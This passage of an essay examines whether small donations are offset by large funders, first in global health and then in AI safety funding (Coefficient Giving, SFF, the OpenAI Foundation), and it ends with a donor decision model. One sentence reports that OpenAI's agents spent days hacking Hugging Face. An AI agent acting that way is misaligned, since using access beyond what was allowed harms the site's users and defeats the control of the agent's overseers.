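The author averaged over a range of dates and rates. The dates came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasts at the time gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. The average value of q was 0.55. With a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030, it fell to about 0.35. Since the funder in the model only supports programmes as good as the one the donor chose, w equals v, and a fully offset gift to one of GiveWell's top charities is worth 55% or 35% of its face value. The post therefore advises small donors to give slightly below the large funder's bar. A programme at 8 times the value of cash transfers is worth only 4.4 times after the 55% discount factor is applied, so a programme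 at 5 times that no large funder would support is better.

The author thought the effect was real but probably smaller than in the model, partly because the model's funder never changes how fast he spends, even as AGI approaches. A commenter pointed out that years might pass between the first AGI and a transformed economy, which would give the funder time to spend. When the author made a rough correction for this, assuming about a 40% chance of such a slow transition, the result rose by around 5 percentage points.

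Since 2022 the two inputs have moved in opposite directions. Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, some in 2027 or 2028, earlier than the midpoint of even the post's shorter timeline. If Good Ventures still spent at its old rate, q would be far below 0.35.

But Good Ventures is spending faster. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Cari Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, which would eventually use up their fortune. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further rise, which brings the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. These sums don't determine f, because the fortune has grown too. But they make Gabriel's scenario,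 in which the money is never spent, less likely than it was in 2016, and they contradict the post's assumption of a constant pace.

It also matters who holds the freed money. Good Ventures has promised GiveWell fixed sums for 2027 and 2028, so if a small gift to a bed-net charity leads GiveWell to make a smaller grant there, the difference stays with GiveWell. GiveWell raises money to grant it and has no fortune to preserve, so q is probably close to 1 for the small donor.

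Her remaining worry is w, because a lot of new money may be coming. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive estimates that new donors could give around $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and the owners give away 10% of their assets annually. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of this goes to global health, funders will have to work further down their lists, and a dollar that a small donor frees for a large funder today will do less good if the funder waits until 2030 to spend it. Reid cites the expected growth in philanthropy as a reason to spend more now.

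### Who ought to pay

Even if an offset gift does some good, it may be unfair to ask for it. Gabriel's fairness objection, in his IEET post, rests on the principle that, other things being equal, those most able to pay should pay. Effective altruists often say that giving is no sacrifice because they do it gladly. Gabriel replies that they are glad because they think their gifts make a difference to poor people. They are wrong about that if the billionaire would have paid anyway, and if their gifts do make a difference, it is because richer people are not doing their share.

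The first half of this dilemma is weaker if q and w are high, since the donor has then helped pay for another programme. If q is zero, she has given up $5,000 to make a billionaire $5,000 richer, and the complaint is entirely fair. The second half is a complaint against the billionaire, and it doesn't help a child who has no net. Gabriel accepts this. He thinks individuals must step in when large donors really hold back, and he objects that the large donors have forced this on them.

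A donor might also ask whether she has done her part if her gift is offset. In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, a chapter in the same collection as *The Hidden Zero Problem*, Barry and Lawford-Smith consider a woman who gives 15% of her income to save one person, when she should have known that someone else would save that person first. They think she has wasted her money and still has her duty to assist, because a sacrifice alone does not satisfy it.

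She lacked a reasonable belief that her money would help, by which they mean a belief that responds to the evidence readily available to her. By contrast, a donor has still done what anyone could reasonably ask if her payment is lost through bad luck, such as when so many people give to the Against Malaria Foundation at once that its servers crash. A person can also satisfy the duty by actually helping, even without good grounds for expecting to, as long as she meant to help. A businessman whose failed investment happens to benefit the poor gets no credit, because he was only trying to make money.

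By these conditions, a donor has done her part if she trusts a published figure and has no reason to suspect that a billionaire will top up the charity, but not if she knows that he will and that he will keep the money her gift saves him. If she has good reason to think he will spend that money on another useful programme, her gift is still a means of helping people, though not the people she had in mind.

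That gift may still count for less than its full amount. Barry and Lawford-Smith are drawn to, but do not fully defend, the idea that a person who helps inefficiently still owes the difference between the good she did and the good she could have done. A donor whose $5,000 was worth only 48% of its face value would then have to give more, at least if she could have found a charity where nobody would have offset her gift.

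## Does the problem apply to donations for AI safety?

Budolfson and Spears discuss only global health charities, as the philosopher Dylan Balfour noted in his review of the collection, so applying the hidden zero problem to AI safety goes beyond their work. Balfour wondered whether very rich donors also back effective altruism's other causes, such as animal welfare and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). If they don't, an individual's gift might do more good there. AI safety, which covers research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, belongs mostly under existential risk. In 2026 it has very rich backers, and one of them provides most of the money.

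### Who pays for AI safety

The biggest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

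The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller than Coefficient Giving. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). JuanGarcia (2025) calculated in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* that about $29 million of this was for AI. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Even if it distributed $40 million, all for AI, Coefficient Giving would still be committing 25 times as much. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants cover several years, so the gap in yearly spending is narrower.

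The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could change this situation. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but made only about $41 million in grants that year. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money will go to the safety of AI models.

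Governments contribute too. The British government's AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund with £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It has chosen its first 60 grantees.

AI companies have also created wealthy potential donors. The Associated Press reported that the 80% pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company will keep its safety research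 in-house and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible.

The money may also arrive slowly. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, expect most of the new donors to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money on. Only about a quarter of the assets leave these accounts each year, and a substantial part of that goes into other donor-advised funds.

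Much of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic, though they reportedly moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If the companies' shares fell sharply, the big funders would have less money to top up groups' budgets, so an individual's gift would be more likely to increase a group's total funding.

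### From gift to budget

The first factor, dB/dD, varies from group to group. Even when one funder dominates a field, it does not necessarily top up every group's budget.

Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users. If that sum is fixed, another donor's $5,000 gift adds $5,000 to Redwood's budget for as long as the grant lasts. The offset would come at renewal, when Coefficient Giving looks at how much money Redwood has left and how much more it needs.

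A $5,000 donation usually won't change a grant of that size, but the reasoning about thresholds applies here too. Suppose the funder subtracts a group's savings from its needs and rounds the answer to the nearest million. A $5,000 gift then has about a 0.5% chance of reducing the next grant by $1 million, so on average it reduces the grant by $5,000. The donor avoids this offset only if the funder really ignores small donations, for example by subtracting only what other foundations give.

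SFF's method could also produce an offset. Its evaluators estimate the value of each further dollar to each applicant, and the process turns their estimates into recommended grants. If a group has already raised $300,000 elsewhere, its most urgent needs may be covered, so the evaluators have reason to value the next dollar less and recommend a smaller grant. Another applicant might not get the difference. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million after SFF had estimated $10–20 million, so the total evidently isn't fixed, and some of the freed money may stay with Tallinn.

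Groups that the main funder, Coefficient Giving, turns down are at the other end. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. According to a copy of its notice on the grants website Granted AI, it closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 and moved staff towards finding gaps themselves. It still expects to give more to AI governance overall, but a small policy group that its staff haven't noticed probably has a crowd-out rate near zero.

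For a group that a funder supports only up to a cap, the effect depends on the kind of cap. If the funder will give at most $1 million and the group could use more, another donor's dollar raises the budget by a dollar. If the funder will pay at most a share *s* of the budget, and is willing to pay that full share, then with O standing for everyone else's gifts

B = O + sB, so B = O / (1 − s)

and each outside dollar raises the budget by 1/(1 − s) dollars. With a cap of 50%, that is two dollars, one from the donor and one that the funder can now add.

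SFF made such an arrangement explicit in 2025, when it introduced matching pledges. Under these, Tallinn adds to outside donations at a set rate, such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars per dollar, up to a limit. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million took this form. For METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, $428,000 of a recommended $548,000 depended on outside gifts. SFF's aims include attracting other donors and making groups less dependent on a single source of money. But, as with any match, a donation brings METR extra money from Tallinn only if part of the pledge would otherwise go unclaimed.

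#### Giving to what large funders avoid

Some effective altruists have turned these differences into a strategy, in which a donor decides how all the field's money ought to be divided and then gives to whatever the large funders underfund. Suppose she thinks policy work should get 30% of the money and research the rest, but policy work gets only 10%. If she divides her $5,000 in the proportions she favours, she sends $3,500 to research, which already has more than its share. By her own standards, she does better to give it all to policy work.

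A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found this uncooperative and possibly destructive. His example involved fund managers, but it also applies to donors. Suppose a hundred people give equal amounts. Fifty want all the money to go to technical research, and fifty want it split evenly between research and policy. If they all follow their own views, research gets 75% and policy 25%, which seems a fair compromise if each side is equally likely to be right. But if the second fifty respond to the first by giving only to policy, the total is split evenly, exactly as they wanted, and the first fifty's views have no influence on the result.

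The strategy also rewards secrecy. A donor has the most influence if she hides her plans, waits until everyone else has given, and then adjusts the total to the level she prefers. If large funders reasoned this way, they would stop publishing their grants, and small donors would lose the information they need to estimate crowd-out. The strategy's proponent agreed that these would be awful norms. He replied that the problem comes from applying game theory to donations in general, and that donors can learn from the idea without taking it that far.

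The objection is strongest when donors disagree about what is worth funding and have similar sums to spend, since a person with $5,000 can hardly override a funder that commits $1 billion a year. It is weak when a large funder has left an area for a reason other than such disagreement. Good Ventures withdrew from several areas because it wanted to be selective about which fights it took on. Moskovitz has said he favours others funding those areas, so a donor who openly does so is not working against anyone.

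### From budget to activity

If a gift does increase a group's budget, the next factor, dA/dB, depends on whether money limits the group's work. For the large organisations, it often doesn't. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on staff time. Founders with the reputation of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman are also scarcer than money. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute where he wants to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

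Still, more money can increase safety work even when people are scarce. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to spend more on computing power and to offer higher salaries. A research group with staff and ideas but too few chips can use another $5,000 to run more experiments within days. A higher salary adds a person to the field if it attracts an engineer who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. But if it attracts someone from another safety group, one group does more and the other does less. Someone who examined only the first group would then find dA/dB well above zero, although the field's total activity had barely changed.

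Money is more often the limit for individuals and small projects. An independent researcher without a salary may have to take another job, and a few thousand dollars can pay for another month or two of work. Some funds make grants of this size to individuals and new projects, but at least one is reorganising and may pay late. A donor who knows the researcher and can judge the work may be able to help sooner.

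Coefficient Giving also argues that money received now is more valuable than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This favours giving before the new AI fortunes reach charities. But Coefficient Giving is itself spending faster, partly for this reason. The first reason it gives is that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within the next few years. Because of this faster spending, the groups best able to grow may already have the money they need.

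### From activity to good

The last factor, dG/dA, is the hardest to estimate. A charity that distributes bed nets can draw on randomised trials, but nobody can run a trial of whether a paper on alignment made a catastrophe less likely, so AI safety has no estimate comparable to $5,000 per life saved.

However, Gabriel's question about who would have done the work otherwise also arises in another form, because AI companies do safety research too, with much larger budgets than most nonprofits have. If a company would have produced the same result anyway, a nonprofit that gets there first has only made it available sooner, perhaps by a few months. That could still be valuable if dangerous systems are close, but it is worth much less than the discovery itself.

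The companies have a commercial reason to do some of this work, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Zaremba says that AI companies invest substantial resources in model safety, and sees a need for independent institutions that evaluate models and public infrastructure for checking whether companies deploy them safely. OpenAI intends to continue its own alignment research and pay outsiders to pursue complementary approaches. Both have an interest in appearing responsible, so these statements are weak evidence about how much the companies will do.

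Independent evaluation is useful even if AI companies have good intentions, because a company can test its own model as thoroughly as anyone but can't give outsiders a judgement they have reason to trust. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Work like this is less likely to duplicate what a company would do. A group that investigates AI companies may also be more credible if some of its income comes from people with no stake in them. An ordinary donor's gift could then do some good even if a large funder reduces its own grant by the same amount, because the group would depend less on AI wealth while its budget stayed the same.

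The factor can also be negative. Some safety research makes AI systems more useful, and so may bring more money into AI and speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it, and it became a standard part of turning language models into commercial chatbots. People still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

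One common defence is that companies would soon have found the technique themselves. If so, the donation does less harm, but it also does less good, because the companies would have gained the technique's safety benefits anyway. The net effect still depends on how much the research advances safety compared with capabilities, which varies by project. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably does little to make the model more capable, while a method for making agents reliable over long tasks could do a lot.

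If dG/dA is negative for some group, a gift that raises its budget does harm, so crowd-out is better. When a large funder fully offsets the gift, the group's budget doesn't change and the funder just has more money for something else.

### A comparison of two groups

The formula that includes freed money shows how much these considerations can matter. Suppose a donor is choosing between two groups, and let 1.0 stand for the good that an additional dollar does in group A's budget. Coefficient Giving supports group A generously, and the donor puts its crowd-out rate at 0.8. Group B does 0.7 per dollar, but no large funder supports it, and its crowd-out rate is 0.1. She thinks a freed dollar is worth 0.5. (All of these numbers are invented.)

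Group A: 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

Group B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68

Group B does less good with each dollar it spends, but it is the better place for her gift. The result depends on what the large funder does with the money she frees.

| Value of a freed dollar | Gift to group A | Gift to group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

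The two gifts are equally good when a freed dollar is worth about 0.61, and she should choose group A if it is worth more. If a freed dollar is worth 0.5, she should still choose group A if she has overestimated how much the funder will cut back and the group's crowd-out rate is actually below 0.64.

A freed dollar may be worth fairly little in AI safety at the moment. If Coefficient Giving is short of staff time rather than money, another $5,000 in its account won't quickly become another grant. But an individual who funds a small group well enough that it never needs to apply to Coefficient Giving also saves the staff from investigating a proposal, and that time may be worth more than the money.

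The donor's figures for the quality of each group are probably the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much good an alignment team does, which is far more than the difference between 1.0 and 0.7. The crowd-out rate is normally between 0 and 1, and the donor can learn something about it by asking.

### What a donor can ask

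She can begin by asking the recipient how much of its budget comes from its largest funder, when that grant ends, and whether the funder set the sum in advance or considers the group's other income. If the group has an unclaimed matching pledge, she should ask whether it expects to claim the whole amount without her donation. She should also ask what it would do with another $5,000 that it can't do now. "Run the experiments we had to cut" is a better answer than "general support", and a group that has been trying to fill the same two posts for a year probably needs applicants more than money.

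If a large funder has turned the group down, it may have found the work weak, in which case a low crowd-out rate doesn't make the group worth funding. But the funder may also have lacked the time to evaluate the group, or have wanted to avoid a controversy that doesn't bother the donor.

The group has an interest in telling her that her gift will make a difference, so she should also question the funder, if it will answer. If this group raised another $50,000 from individuals, would the next grant be smaller, and by how much? Where would the savings go, and when? Staff who haven't thought about it may say, and even believe, that they don't adjust for small gifts. She can also check the group's accounts. If individual donations rose sharply one year and the funder's next grant fell by a similar amount while the group's plans stayed the same, that is better evidence of how the funder responds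 to donations than a general assurance.
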